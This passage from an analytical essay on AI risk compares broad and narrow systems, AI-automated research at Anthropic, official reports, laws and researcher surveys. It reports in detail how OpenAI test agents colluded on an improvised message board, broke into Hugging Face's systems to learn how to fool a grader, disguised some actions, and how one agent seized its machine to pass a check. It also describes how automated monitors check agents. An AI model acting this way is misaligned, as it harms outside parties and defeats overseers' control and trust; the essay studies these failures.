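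Developers have been more cautious than the trial alone would justify. When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, it treated the model as "High" in biology, its level for models that could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat. In the same month, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 with protections meant for models that might significantly help people with basic technical training obtain such weapons. Both companies first took these steps in 2025 because they could not rule out the danger, and neither claimed to have proved it. Their decisions depend heavily on written tests and expert opinion, which show what a model knows. Hong and colleagues measured what people could do with that knowledge in a laboratory, which is a more direct measure of the danger.

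### Why the combination is worse

In *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023), the biosecurity researcher Jonas Sandbrink argued that chat models could enable more people to cause harm, while design models could increase the harm that the most capable people cause. But a chat model that only explains existing knowledge does not give anyone abilities beyond those of today's experts, and a design model is of little use to someone who cannot operate it or judge its results.

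A broad model could remove the second limit by running the specialised tool on the user's behalf. Suppose, for illustration, that a design model doubles the harm a misuser could do, and a chat model makes five times as many people able to cause harm. Expected harm doubles with the design model alone and rises fivefold with the chat model alone. With both, it rises tenfold if the two effects are independent and those people can also use the design model.

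The combination also makes it possible to intervene through the broad model. A company that runs a chat model on its own computers can refuse requests, watch for suspicious patterns and close accounts, which nobody can do for a design model that people have already downloaded. Safeguards on the broad model may therefore partly make up for the lack of safeguards on the narrow one. This protection is much weaker if a comparable broad model is also free to download, and it doesn't stop experts who need no help. Companies that make synthetic DNA can check orders and customers regardless of which models were used. Their screening is a narrow protective service, the kind that Dai feared would arrive too late.

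### Severity, warning and intervention

None of these cases came close to a global catastrophe. The Flash Crash wiped out hundreds of billions of dollars in market value, most of which recovered within the hour. The petrol software may have cost drivers a great deal in total, but only a little each.

| Case | Time available for a response | Who could step in |
|---|---|---|
| Flash Crash | 13 minutes from the start of the sale to the halt | The seller and the exchange |
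| Petrol pricing | Years, once somebody looked for the effect | Competition authorities and lawmakers |
| Open design models | Mostly before publication | Developers, funders and DNA suppliers |
| Chat models run by their developers | As long as the model is in use | The developer |

A slow failure may be no easier to catch than a fast one. Everyone could see the crash within minutes. The German data were public from the start, but it was 2020 before a research team circulated a draft showing what had happened to margins. People paying more had nothing to compare their prices with. If AI gradually weakens people's influence over the economy, as Kulveit and colleagues fear, the early signs may be just as hard to recognise.

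Buyers had been leaving the market for hours before the Flash Crash, so there was some warning. Kirilenko and colleagues cite other researchers who found abnormal trading patterns over the same period, but only afterwards, when they knew which day to study. In the last minutes only an automatic halt was fast enough, and it worked because one exchange ran the whole market for the E-Mini. Agents that deal with one another across many companies and countries have no single exchange that could halt them all, and somebody would have to create one before it was needed.

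The financial cases are a poor guide to how bad a biological one could be. The exchanges could cancel the worst trades that evening because a trade is an entry in a record, and a competition authority can still bring prices down even if it acts years late. Nobody could reverse an epidemic in either of these ways. In biology, the most valuable interventions come before a dangerous model is public or a suspicious order leaves the supplier, when no accident has yet shown that they are necessary.

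## Observation: broad models run in many copies

The trading programs, pricing software and AlphaFold were all narrow. The most capable systems of 2026 are broad models, but companies run each one as many agents at once, so they match neither Bostrom's single agent nor Drexler's collection of specialised services. AI research is a good example, because Drexler made a specific prediction about it and AI companies have begun to publish figures.

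### Automated AI research

Drexler expected machines to take over AI research job by job, without any single system doing everything. In September 2026 Anthropic, the developer of Claude, published a measure of how far this automation had gone inside the company. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude "leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. "Leads" means that Claude completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. This is AL4 on a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human involved. At AL3, Claude does large parts of a task under close direction. More than 90% of the work is now at AL3 or AL4, and none is at AL5.

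These figures are Anthropic's own. The company built the index from internal records such as Slack messages, so the index may miss work that people do without writing about it. The rise from 1% to 26% may also exaggerate how much Claude improved. If staff used to give Claude four instructions for a task and now give it one, the task can move from AL3 to AL4 even though Claude does much the same work.

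The effect on speed is smaller than one might expect from the 26% figure. In a risk report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe AI had doubled the speed (Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026)). These figures can both be true. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and nothing else changed, the rest would still take 74% of the original time, making research about 1.35 times as fast. Even if AI halved the time needed for 90% of the work, research would be only about 1.8 times as fast. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of code has become the bottleneck at Anthropic. By Gwern's argument about Amdahl's law, pressure to remove those reviewers should grow.

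Drexler was largely right about how automation would proceed. It has been partial, people still supervise it, and it already speeds up the research that produces better AI. But he wrongly imagined many different tools doing the work, whereas Anthropic relies heavily on one family of broad models. In August, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on its most-used internal platform.

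Nobody could supervise that many agents by reading their work. Mint describes an automated monitor that checks every action before an agent carries it out. In August it blocked over 21,000 of more than a billion decisions, or about one in 47,000. Some of the blocked actions were probably harmless, and the count excludes any harmful ones the monitor missed. A second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated review, and people look at about 50 of them. If the monitors run on the same base model as the agents, they may have inherited the same faults.

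A few systems also make most of the coding-agent contributions to public software projects. Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026) attributes 136.1 million contributions on the code-sharing site GitHub to particular coding agents. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, made 77% of them, and the top three agents made 91%. Contributions vary in size, and one product can use several companies' models, so these percentages only roughly measure how concentrated the market is.

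Most of this use is narrow in practice. According to The Decoder's report on an Anthropic study, people use agents overwhelmingly for software and hardly at all in other industries. The median step that Claude Code took without human intervention lasted about 45 seconds, though the longest 0.1% grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. A 45-second job done on request is close to what Drexler meant by a service. The longer runs are more like the agents that worried his critics, and an incident in July 2026 showed what can happen when many such agents run together.

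### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The fullest accounts are METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which two METR staff carried out with a researcher from Redwood Research, and OpenAI's own technical report. Both came out on 26 August.

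The test, called ExploitGym, gives an agent a piece of software with a known weakness and asks it to use that weakness to retrieve secret data. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents with some safeguards switched off to measure their full ability. It meant each agent to work alone. Many of the tasks appear to be impossible. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

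Agents with impossible tasks began looking for other ways to get a passing score. On 8 July some of them discovered they could leave messages for one another in an internal service that OpenAI provided only to supply software. METR counted 53 agents and 1,188 messages on the main message board within three hours of the first message. By the end of 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

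About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face, which began in earnest on 11 July. More than 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours beforehand joined in. Agents gained administrator-level access to parts of Hugging Face's systems and downloaded four private collections of code. Early on 12 July, a large share stopped at the same moment, for reasons METR could not establish, and Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day.

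The agents did not need the attack even to cheat. They had already worked out how to produce the secret data for their tasks, but they assumed a grader would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so they could have passed by submitting those answers.

### What the agents were trying to do

METR read the reasoning the agents wrote as they worked and found that they were mainly trying to learn how the grader operated so that they could fool it. An AI model classified the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the attack's peak hour for new agents, and most gave several. Fortune (2026) had reported in July that the agents were looking through Hugging Face's datasets for solutions to the test, and other early accounts also described a search for answers.

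| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the grader, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the software they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

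The two most common reasons are hard to separate, because records of earlier attempts could contain either answers or clues about the grader. METR judged the grader to be the main reason for about 60 agents, and solutions or records for about 30, but had no time to check the classifications closely. OpenAI's technical report still describes the agents as looking for solutions.

An agent trying to fool a grader has a reason to falsify its records, while one that is only looking for an answer can stop once it has one. In about 7% of the transcripts METR examined, agents had disguised some of their actions. All the cases it found were small tests, and the reasoning it saw was about deceiving the automated grader rather than people.

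This is some of the best evidence so far for Bostrom's claim that very different goals lead to the same intermediate ones. Passing a test is a modest goal, yet two-thirds of these agents sought infrastructure or login details that might prove useful later. Thorstad replied that an agent's other values would restrain it, and there were some signs of this. One agent declined to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines because of the ethical risk, and ethical concerns stopped others from emailing a researcher to ask for access to data. But METR found that such hesitation very rarely changed what the agents did. The agents generally recognized that the attack was outside their task, as when one wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra," but they took part anyway.

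They were not trying to take control of anything for its own sake, and METR did not investigate whether they would have done worse things in other circumstances. The incident therefore supports Thorstad's distinction between seeking some power and seeking all of it, but lends little support to his confidence that other values would restrain an agent.

### Breadth, training and numbers

The agents needed broad abilities to carry out the attack as they did. They read the research paper that introduced the test, drew a false conclusion about how OpenAI would grade them, searched the internet, wrote software and persuaded one another to run risky experiments. They also invented personal mailboxes and digital signatures for the board. A program built only to find weaknesses in software could not have done most of this, and would have stopped after failing the impossible tasks.

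But breadth does not explain why the agents used these abilities as they did. OpenAI attributes much of that to training. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. In its training records, the company found cases in which agents had received good scores for cheating or for getting into parts of a computer unrelated to the task. Attempts to get into unrelated parts of a computer became more common over one training run. The rate of unauthorised messages between agents stayed about the same, but the more serious ones, such as those that passed on data, rose sharply. Some agents had also trained while an earlier message board existed.

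OpenAI thinks agents improvise such boards because they were trained with an official collaboration tool and carried the habit over to situations without it. This would resemble a result from Wang and colleagues, who rewarded a model for cheating on programming tasks and found that it became more willing to sabotage oversight.

Comparing the two models in the attack could help separate the effects of training from those of breadth, but OpenAI has not published how many agents it started on each. About 95% of the agents involved ran on the research model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model of comparable scale. If 95% of all the agents OpenAI started ran on the research model, agents on the two models were about equally likely to take part, but if only half did, those on the research model were about 19 times as likely.

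In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that agents' tendency to break into systems outside the task could fall more than 100-fold when they ran with the software and instructions from its commercial products. If that result holds up, the same broad model's safety can depend heavily on how a company runs it. But customers can often change those instructions, which makes them a weaker protection than training that removes the tendency.

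METR believes that the group of copies achieved several things that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have achieved alone. For example, an agent cannot find out what happens after it submits its answer, because its run ends there. Some agents arranged on the board for information from that moment to reach the others, at some risk to their own scores. Others agreed to experiments that, if unsuccessful, would almost certainly make them fail.

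The ability to share discoveries probably mattered more than the number of agents. Suppose an attack requires three discoveries, and each agent has a one in 1,000 chance of making each one. If 1,200 agents work separately, the chance that any of them makes all three is about one in a million. If they share what they find, the group has a 70% chance of making each discovery and about a one in three chance of making all three. Copies of one model tend to have the same ideas and blind spots, so the real advantage would be smaller, but it could still be very large.

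Similarity also helped the agents cooperate. METR often saw agents understand messages that looked far too short to make sense, and suggests that they shared context because they were copies of the same or similar models working on similar tasks. It noticed none of the free-riding that earlier experiments had found in reasoning models, though training for collaboration could also explain its absence. Drexler had argued that collusion is fragile because a single defector can expose it. One agent did decide that the activity was malicious and did not take part, but the attack continued.

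One agent came to act somewhat like an orchestrator, though nobody had appointed it. METR estimates that it sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active, and that orders originating with it reached 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents. Every agent in the group was already broad, so the group was not a patchwork AGI. The agents specialised only by taking on different parts of the work. They also coordinated badly at times. For example, one agent gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a risky plan and then went ahead.

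### One agent alone

OpenAI also describes what a single agent did during training. It had to publish a post on a social media site that ran on its own computer, and the post's timestamp had to be exactly noon on a particular day. The site had no way to set the time. The agent searched the computer, found that its browser had far more control over the machine than it needed, used this to take over the machine and change the time, and received a good score.

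Like the agents that attacked Hugging Face, this agent exceeded its task because it could not finish the job in the intended way and kept looking for another. It had no help from other agents, so breadth and training were enough to produce the misbehaviour. A developer could have found it by testing one agent on a task with a missing tool. But the damage was confined to one computer in a training run, and other agents could not build on what this one had learned.

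An earlier case suggests how much agents can gain by communicating. On 8 May, an agent with a spreadsheet task could not open the files it needed, tried to break out to the internet and failed. A few days later, other agents began leaving one another notes. By 26 May, some had reached the internet, partly by using information from those notes. The notes clearly helped, though more attempts or further training might have led to the same result without them.

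Information also remained available after the agents that wrote it had stopped running. In a separate test on 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found material that earlier agents had left in the shared service and used it to regain administrator access. Shutting down a dangerous agent may therefore not be enough if other agents can still read what it wrote.

### What incident reports can establish

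People know about the attack because its victim noticed it. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, three days before the alert that led OpenAI to its own agents. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes earlier warnings that OpenAI had missed. Some of its staff had seen agents exchanging messages in May. On 27 June an alert led responders to an improvised message board in an earlier run of the same test, and they allowed the run to continue. Similar behaviour that harms nobody outside a company is much less likely to become public, so published incidents can't show how often agents behave this way.

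OpenAI also had a lot of influence over the investigation. It set the dates METR could examine and could remove non-public information from the text. The two agreed on seven questions. Six were close to ones METR had already proposed for investigations of this kind, and OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the test itself had contributed to the behaviour. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000, for its analysis. It stands by its conclusions but says some of its drafting decisions reflected a concern that harsh treatment might discourage companies from inviting investigators in.

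How the behaviour arose in training was outside METR's scope, so almost all the evidence on that question comes from OpenAI. The company has an obvious interest in presenting the attack as what it calls "a rare and unexpected confluence of events". But it has also published evidence that its own agents had been improvising message boards since May, which counts against that description. METR mentions reports of such boards in incidents involving other companies' agents too.

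METR's investigators had more than a thousand transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and had to leave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol. Agents running on that model had taken part in the attack. The investigators caught it making mistakes and too readily accepting the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and they could not rule out that it had lied. This is a real case of the problem with using copies of a model to check one another, and METR had no practical alternative in the six days it spent at OpenAI.

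The most serious gap is the lack of a comparison group. METR studied only the agents that used the message board, out of the tens of thousands that OpenAI had started, so it could not say why most never joined. To separate the causes, researchers would have to give the same tasks to one agent and to many, with and without a way to communicate, using versions of the model from before and after the relevant training. METR could not run new tests on the research model because OpenAI had deactivated it. The Decoder reports that METR wants future investigations to trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and check whether the developer's remedies work, which it says could take weeks or months.

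## Documents: which risks research agendas, official reports and laws cover

Funders and governments are more likely to pay for experiments on groups of agents, such as those needed to explain the Hugging Face attack, if they already see such groups as dangerous. Their research agendas, official reports and laws record which dangers they have considered.

### Three perspectives on AI

In *AI Governance* (2020), the political scientist Allan Dafoe compared three ways of thinking about advanced AI. People who take the superintelligence perspective imagine an agent far more capable than any human, and fear that it will take control or wipe out humanity. Dafoe thinks this perspective is most useful if AI improves so quickly that one system far surpasses the rest. The perspective directs attention to making that system safe, and to races in which developers neglect safety to finish first.

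In the ecology perspective, there are many different AI systems, some of them agents and others more like services or companies. Together they may outperform people at strategically important tasks. Dafoe's examples are Drexler's AI services and Hanson's book *The Age of Em*, in which machine minds displace people economically without a single moment of takeover. Most economists and policy analysts are closer to a third view, that AI is a general-purpose technology like steam power or electricity. In this view, even mundane systems could make surveillance cheaper, concentrate markets in fewer companies or reduce the share of income that goes to workers.

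People who picture a single superintelligence tend to look for the last moment when someone could have prevented a disaster by being more careful or better motivated. Dafoe argues that this misses structural risks, which no one could have prevented that way. The combustion engine led to climate change and made new kinds of warfare possible, but no engine maker could have prevented either by building a safer engine. The other two perspectives have the opposite weakness, since someone who compares AI to electricity has little reason to ask whether it would resist being switched off.

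Dafoe wrote that an uncontrolled superintelligent agent would be enough to create existential risk, but that the risk could also arise without one. Existential risk means the risk of human extinction or of some other permanent loss of humanity's potential. For example, narrow software that analyses satellite images might do exactly what its owner wants and make it easier to find a country's hidden missiles. That country's government might then fear losing them in a surprise attack and be readier to launch them early.

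This is a good reason not to study superintelligence alone, but it doesn't show how to divide the effort. A large enough asteroid would also be sufficient for extinction, yet few people would spend most of the money for preventing extinction on astronomy. Dafoe calls dangers like the missile example risk factors, and points out that reducing smoking can do more against cancer than investing in chemotherapy. The comparison is persuasive only if AI adds a lot to the risk of war, and he did not try to estimate how much it adds.

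He recommended a broad portfolio. The more someone fears that a single superintelligence will arrive soon, the more sense it makes to concentrate on the few groups likely to build it. Someone who thinks the danger is spread over many scenarios also needs help from economists, lawyers and military experts. None of the three perspectives depends on whether individual systems are broad or narrow; a million copies of one broad model with different owners, for example, would also be an ecology.

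### Official reports

The scientific report that governments set up after the 2023 AI Safety Summit covers only broad systems. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines general-purpose AI as models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks, and concentrates on "emerging risks", which arise at the frontier of what these systems can do. The 2025 edition also covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. Bengio and colleagues left these out of the 2026 report because they thought their analysis would be most useful where uncertainty was greatest, and because a United Nations panel would consider AI's wider effects.

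The report's scope excludes ordinary petrol-pricing software and the program that sold E-Minis before the Flash Crash. A subject's absence therefore doesn't mean that the experts thought it unimportant, but a minister who reads only this report could easily take its contents as a list of the main dangers of AI.

Bengio and colleagues cover harm that arises between broad systems, but only briefly and mostly as a reliability problem. They warn that errors can spread between agents and that agents built on the same base model may fail together. They found little evidence of such failures in deployed systems, and thought it unclear how far earlier research on groups of simpler programs applies to agents based on language models. They used evidence published before December 2025, so the Hugging Face attack came too late to include.

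Bengio and colleagues give loss of control its own section and define it as "one or more" general-purpose systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. This definition covers a group of agents as well as Bostrom's single one. The report also discusses jobs and people's ability to make their own decisions, which are closer to Dafoe's structural risks. It therefore includes something from each of Dafoe's perspectives, but only for broad systems.

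*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) came out of a meeting in May 2026 with more than 100 participants from 13 countries. It similarly covers general-purpose AI and explicitly leaves out narrow systems such as self-driving cars. This is reasonable for cars, which already have their own regulators, but some narrow systems have no regulator of their own.

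The agenda covers groups of agents more clearly. Casper and colleagues want researchers to attack several agents working together to find their weaknesses, and to monitor groups of agents once people are using them. A companion report on managing agents includes "multi-agent stability" among its ten principles, but notes that methods for multi-agent systems are less mature than some of the others. Both documents define their scope in a way that excludes most narrow systems. They accept multi-agent failure as a subject, though there is little evidence about it. More research could provide that evidence, but most narrow systems would remain excluded until somebody changed the scope.

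### The European Union's two sets of rules

The European Union's AI Act regulates both broad and narrow systems. Its rules for general-purpose models apply however customers use the models. Every developer of such a model must publish a summary of the training data and adopt a policy for complying with copyright law. Developers must also document their models and give information to companies that build on them, but free and open-source models are exempt from this unless they pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (individual calculations). Developers of models with systemic risk must also test them by attacking them, reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.

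The term "systemic risk" is confusing here. Bengio and colleagues point out that the Act uses it for the risk of large-scale harm from a general-purpose model, whereas they use it for risks from the widespread use of AI across society. Neither meaning is the same as multi-agent failure. However, the voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models includes collusion and conflict with other AI systems among the tendencies that developers should consider.

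The EU AI Act classes systems as high-risk based on their use, regardless of how broad they are. High-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring and marking exams, as well as keeping a medical device or another regulated product safe. A program that only ranks job applications can therefore be high-risk. Developers of high-risk systems must manage risks, use suitable data, keep records and make human oversight possible.

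California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act is much narrower than the European law. It covers only broad models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold for systemic risk. Developers must report serious safety incidents, and those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

| Rules | What brings a system under them | Main duties | Dates |
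|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose models | Breadth, with stricter rules above 10²⁵ operations | Training-data summary; documentation, with an exemption for most open-source models; testing and incident reports for the largest models | Duties began in August 2025; the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026 |
| EU, high-risk systems | The use | Risk management, suitable data, records and human oversight | December 2027 for listed uses; August 2028 for regulated products |
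| California, frontier models | Breadth and more than 10²⁶ operations | Safety plans from large developers; incident reports | Since January 2026 |

The high-risk duties were due in August 2026 and August 2027, but a 2026 amendment, the Omnibus, postponed them. For 16 months, the European Commission can therefore fine the developer of a broad model while the Act's main duties for a narrow hiring program do not yet apply. Laws on discrimination and data protection still apply to hiring programs during that time. The Commission proposed the delay largely because the technical standards that companies needed were not ready, so the delay does not mean that European lawmakers consider broad models more dangerous.

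German petrol-pricing software probably falls outside both sets of European rules, since it is narrow and setting fuel prices is not on the list of high-risk uses. The E-Mini selling program might not count as AI, because the Act excludes software that only follows rules written by people. But AI legislation is only part of the law that applies to narrow systems. European financial law already requires trading firms to test their algorithms and exchanges to be able to halt trading, and competition law forbids companies to agree on prices.

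### What counts as a catastrophe in California

The California law defines a catastrophic risk as one in which a frontier model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of a few things:

- given expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human supervision
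- evaded the control of its developer or user

The words "single incident" exclude many of the harms that worry writers on multi-agent risk. If AI agents running on frontier models kept prices high and cost a million households $2,000 each, the $2 billion loss would not qualify, because it would come from many small purchases and charging high prices is not on the law's list. The slow loss of human influence described by Kulveit and colleagues would not qualify either, even if it ended in a disaster far larger than the law's threshold.

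Lawmakers have good reasons for writing definitions like this. A developer can estimate how much computing it used, and investigators can usually establish whether 50 people died in one attack. Nobody could say as confidently how much one company's model had contributed to a gradual change in the economy. A law that made developers responsible for any such contribution would be very hard to obey or enforce. Structural risks may need other kinds of law, such as taxes, employment rules and limits on market power.

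### Biological models

The definitions differ most on biological models. Bengio and colleagues count AlphaFold 3 and Evo 2, a model of DNA, as general-purpose AI because scientists can adapt such models to many tasks. A protein-structure model, for example, can also help predict how proteins interact or where small molecules will attach to them. Both models are still narrow in the sense that they have little use outside biology.

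Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a model is normally general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, images or video. Evo 2 took roughly 2 × 10²⁴ operations to train, which exceeds the threshold, but it generates DNA sequences. It therefore probably falls outside the European rules for general-purpose models, although an international panel of experts considers it general-purpose. It also falls outside the California law, whose threshold is about 50 times Evo 2's training compute.

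President Biden's executive order of October 2023 addressed this problem directly. It required developers to report models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, but lowered the threshold to 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Training Evo 2 took about 20 times the lower threshold, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, shortly before the model came out.

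Even the lower threshold would have missed some dangerous tools, because the amount of computing behind a narrow tool is a poor guide to what it can do. Bengio and colleagues describe how researchers needed only trivial changes to turn a program for making molecules less toxic into one for making them more toxic, a danger that came from the program's purpose and had little to do with its size.

Bengio and colleagues also found that safeguards on specialised biological tools tend to lag behind those on general-purpose systems. Some developers leave data on pathogens out of training, but users can remove many safeguards from a model that anyone can download. Casper and colleagues recommend worldwide screening of orders for synthetic DNA, which would avoid having to classify models.

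### What safety researchers publish

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) sorts 80 safety papers by subject. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published the papers between January 2022 and July 2024. The largest group, 31 papers, was about improving the human feedback that developers use in training. Another 19 were about interpretability, the study of how a model works internally. None was mainly about multi-agent safety.

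The 2024 count by Delaney and colleagues does not show that the companies ignored the subject. They searched partly by words in titles and by the first author's employer, and assigned each paper to one category, so they missed some relevant work at DeepMind, including Melting Pot, a set of tests for cooperation between agents. The count is also out of date. They found no papers on controlling models that may be misaligned, but by August 2026 Anthropic had a monitor checking its agents' actions before they took effect.

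Their explanation for the gap may have held up better. If one company's model causes harm, people know whom to blame, but if several companies' systems cause it together, each company can blame the others. Companies therefore have less to lose from multi-agent failures. Customers do want agents that work together, which gives companies a commercial reason to study miscoordination. It gives them less reason to study collusion, since a shop might welcome a pricing agent that keeps prices high.

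*Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) gives a larger and newer count, covering 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences between 2020 and 2025. A language model classified each paper from its title and abstract. Safety papers rose from 0.5% of the total in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025. Of the 2,182 safety papers, 761 were mainly about interpretability, 422 about attacking models to find weaknesses, 398 about alignment training, and only 19 (0.9%) about multi-agent safety.

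That number is probably too low as well. The ten conferences do not include the main one for multi-agent systems research, and economists usually publish work on pricing programs in their own journals. If the count missed four out of five papers on multi-agent safety and none on other subjects, the true number would be 95, still only about 4% of the total. The share is small under any plausible correction, even though specialists surveyed in *Expert Survey* (2025) ranked two multi-agent topics seventh and eighth among 105 research areas.

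The same data cannot show how much research concerns narrow systems, because Silva put the robustness of narrow models in a separate class. Such choices change the totals considerably. *Brainrot* (2026) reports more than 2,000 safety papers in 2025, about 12% of all papers at a set of conferences that overlaps with Silva's, while Silva found 1,282. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a review of the safety literature, reports that a significant portion of papers concern safe reinforcement learning, which aims to let systems learn by trial and error without doing damage. Much of that work uses simulated robots and other fairly narrow systems, so a wider definition of safety includes more research on narrow AI.

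Silva mainly wanted to find out whether safety research addresses harm to Black people, and none of the 2,182 abstracts named Black communities. Silva acknowledges that safety and ethics research are separate partly because of definitions that place most work on social bias under ethics. But only 11% of the safety papers mentioned any harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of the ethics papers. Silva argues that researchers do not separate safety from ethics by how severe the harm is. This is a serious objection to covering the two subjects in separate reports, because that works only if policymakers give both reports similar weight.

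### Whether broad models deserve the attention

One reply is that broad models receive more attention because they are more dangerous. A single model can help with cyberattacks, biological weapons and fraud, and its faults may pass into every service built on it. A few companies make the leading models, so one good safety method can protect many users. Narrow systems in cars, medicine and finance already have specialist regulators. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were also broad, and training one model better might have prevented the attack without any theory of how groups behave.

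These are good reasons to give broad models most of the effort, but they do not explain well how researchers currently divide it. If researchers chose topics by severity, there should be many papers on the dangers that official reports emphasise. Yet Silva found only 28 papers, or 1.3%, on controlling misaligned models, scheming and deception, tests for dangerous capabilities, and biological risk combined. All of these topics mainly concern broad models, so the imbalance is not simply between broad and narrow systems.

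Secrecy explains some of this, since publishing details of a biological danger can make it worse and companies keep many test results to themselves. Convenience probably matters too. About 94% of the safety papers relied on automated scores, and fewer than 1% used evidence from deployed systems. A student can examine the inside of a downloaded model on a modest budget, but would need data from several companies to study how their agents affect a market. Dangers that arise between systems may receive little research because they are hard to study, whether or not they are serious.

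Paper counts also leave out much of the preparation for a danger. Dafoe guessed that about 80% of the value of AI governance research comes from things other than the written results, such as people who gain expertise and later advise a government. A funder also needs to know what the next project would add, which the counts don't show. The 762nd paper on interpretability might repeat earlier work or make the previous 761 useful for the first time, and the 20th on multi-agent safety might open a new field or lead nowhere.

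## Surveys of researchers, and the arithmetic of priorities

To judge what the next project would add, a funder needs to know roughly how likely each danger is. Advanced AI has never caused a global catastrophe, so nobody can work this out from past cases, and most estimates are researchers' opinions.

### Six explanations for a catastrophe

In August 2020, two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett sent a survey to 135 researchers who worked on AI safety or governance, and 75 replied. The survey told them to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, and asked how likely each of these explanations was:

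- A single AI system with hostile goals quickly became able to dominate the world.
- Several AI systems, accidentally trained to seek influence, caused people to die out or lose all control.
- AI systems pursued goals that were easy to measure in place of what people cared about, and people permanently lost some of their influence.
- AI made a war between people much worse, or caused one.
- People deliberately misused AI.
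- Something else happened.

The first is Bostrom's scenario, and the next two are the halves of Christiano's story in reverse order. The median estimate was between 10% and 12.5% for each of the five named scenarios, and 20% for "something else". Respondents therefore rated the single dominant system about as likely as each of the other named scenarios, although it had received far more study. 69% of respondents said they had lowered their estimate for it since entering the field.

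Respondents disagreed a lot, despite the similar medians. A quarter of them gave the single system 5% or less, and another quarter gave it 20% or more. Every scenario received 70% or more from at least one respondent. Answers for the single system were on average 13 percentage points from the mean, compared with about 28 points if respondents had split into six equal groups, each certain of a different scenario. Respondents also had little confidence in their answers, with a median of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

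Clarke and his colleagues published only part of their results, but the blog post *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* gives some of the rest. The median respondent put the chance of an AI catastrophe at about 10%, and individual answers ranged from 0.1% to 100%. Multiplying the medians, which is a crude method, gives a roughly 1% chance that a single dominant system causes a catastrophe. Respondents tended to worry slightly more about the scenarios closest to their own work. Those in policy gave more weight to war and misuse, and those in technical research to systems that optimise for the wrong thing.

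The survey had serious flaws. Its scenarios overlapped, since a government could misuse AI during a war. Its definition of a catastrophe also seemed to include cases where people used too little AI, such as a nuclear war that a well-designed AI would have prevented. The researchers who ran it agreed that the definition was unclear and asked readers to treat the results with caution.

Only the first scenario specifies how many systems there are, and none of the five specifies whether they are broad or narrow. The influence-seeking systems in the second could all be copies of one broad model. The survey is a useful record of how far specialists had moved away from Bostrom's picture by 2020, but it cannot show what they thought of narrow AI. They also answered before anyone had seen broad models working as agents in large numbers.

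### A wider group of researchers

Since 2016, AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers, most of whom do not work on safety. It published its fourth round in September 2026, from answers given in December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the group emailed 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading venues in 2023, received 2,052 replies and analysed 1,580 of them.

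The median participant gave a 10% chance that AI would lead to human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, up from 5% a year earlier. The mean was higher, at 18.3%, because some participants gave very high figures. AI Impacts combined three versions of the question and found that 51% of participants answered 10% or more.

With a response rate of 10%, the results could easily be biased. Suppose only 34% of all researchers would say 10% or more, but they were twice as likely to reply as everyone else. They would then make up 51% of the replies. Korzekwa and colleagues at AI Impacts checked for this kind of bias in the previous round and found that most groups had responded at similar rates. That is reassuring, but nobody can compare the opinions of people who replied with those of people who did not. AI Impacts also thinks researchers at the leading AI companies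 are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the six venues.

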